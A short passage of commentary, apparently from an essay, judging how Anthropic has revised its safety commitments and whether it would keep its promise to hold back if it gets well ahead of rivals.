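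Anthropic published each of these changes and gave reasons. In the first case, it argued that the dangers at that level didn't depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. In the second, it had already published a report that the policy didn't yet require, on the risk of sabotage by its model. Each decision may have been reasonable. But a company that truly believed in its safeguards should sometimes find, as it approaches a threshold, that they need to be stricter than it planned. The delay in November 2026 is one of the few clear examples of this.

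Anthropic still promises to hold back if it gets well ahead. Keeping that promise would be a harder test, because Anthropic could no longer say that a careless rival was about to overtake it, and it would have to give up the most valuable lead in the industry.
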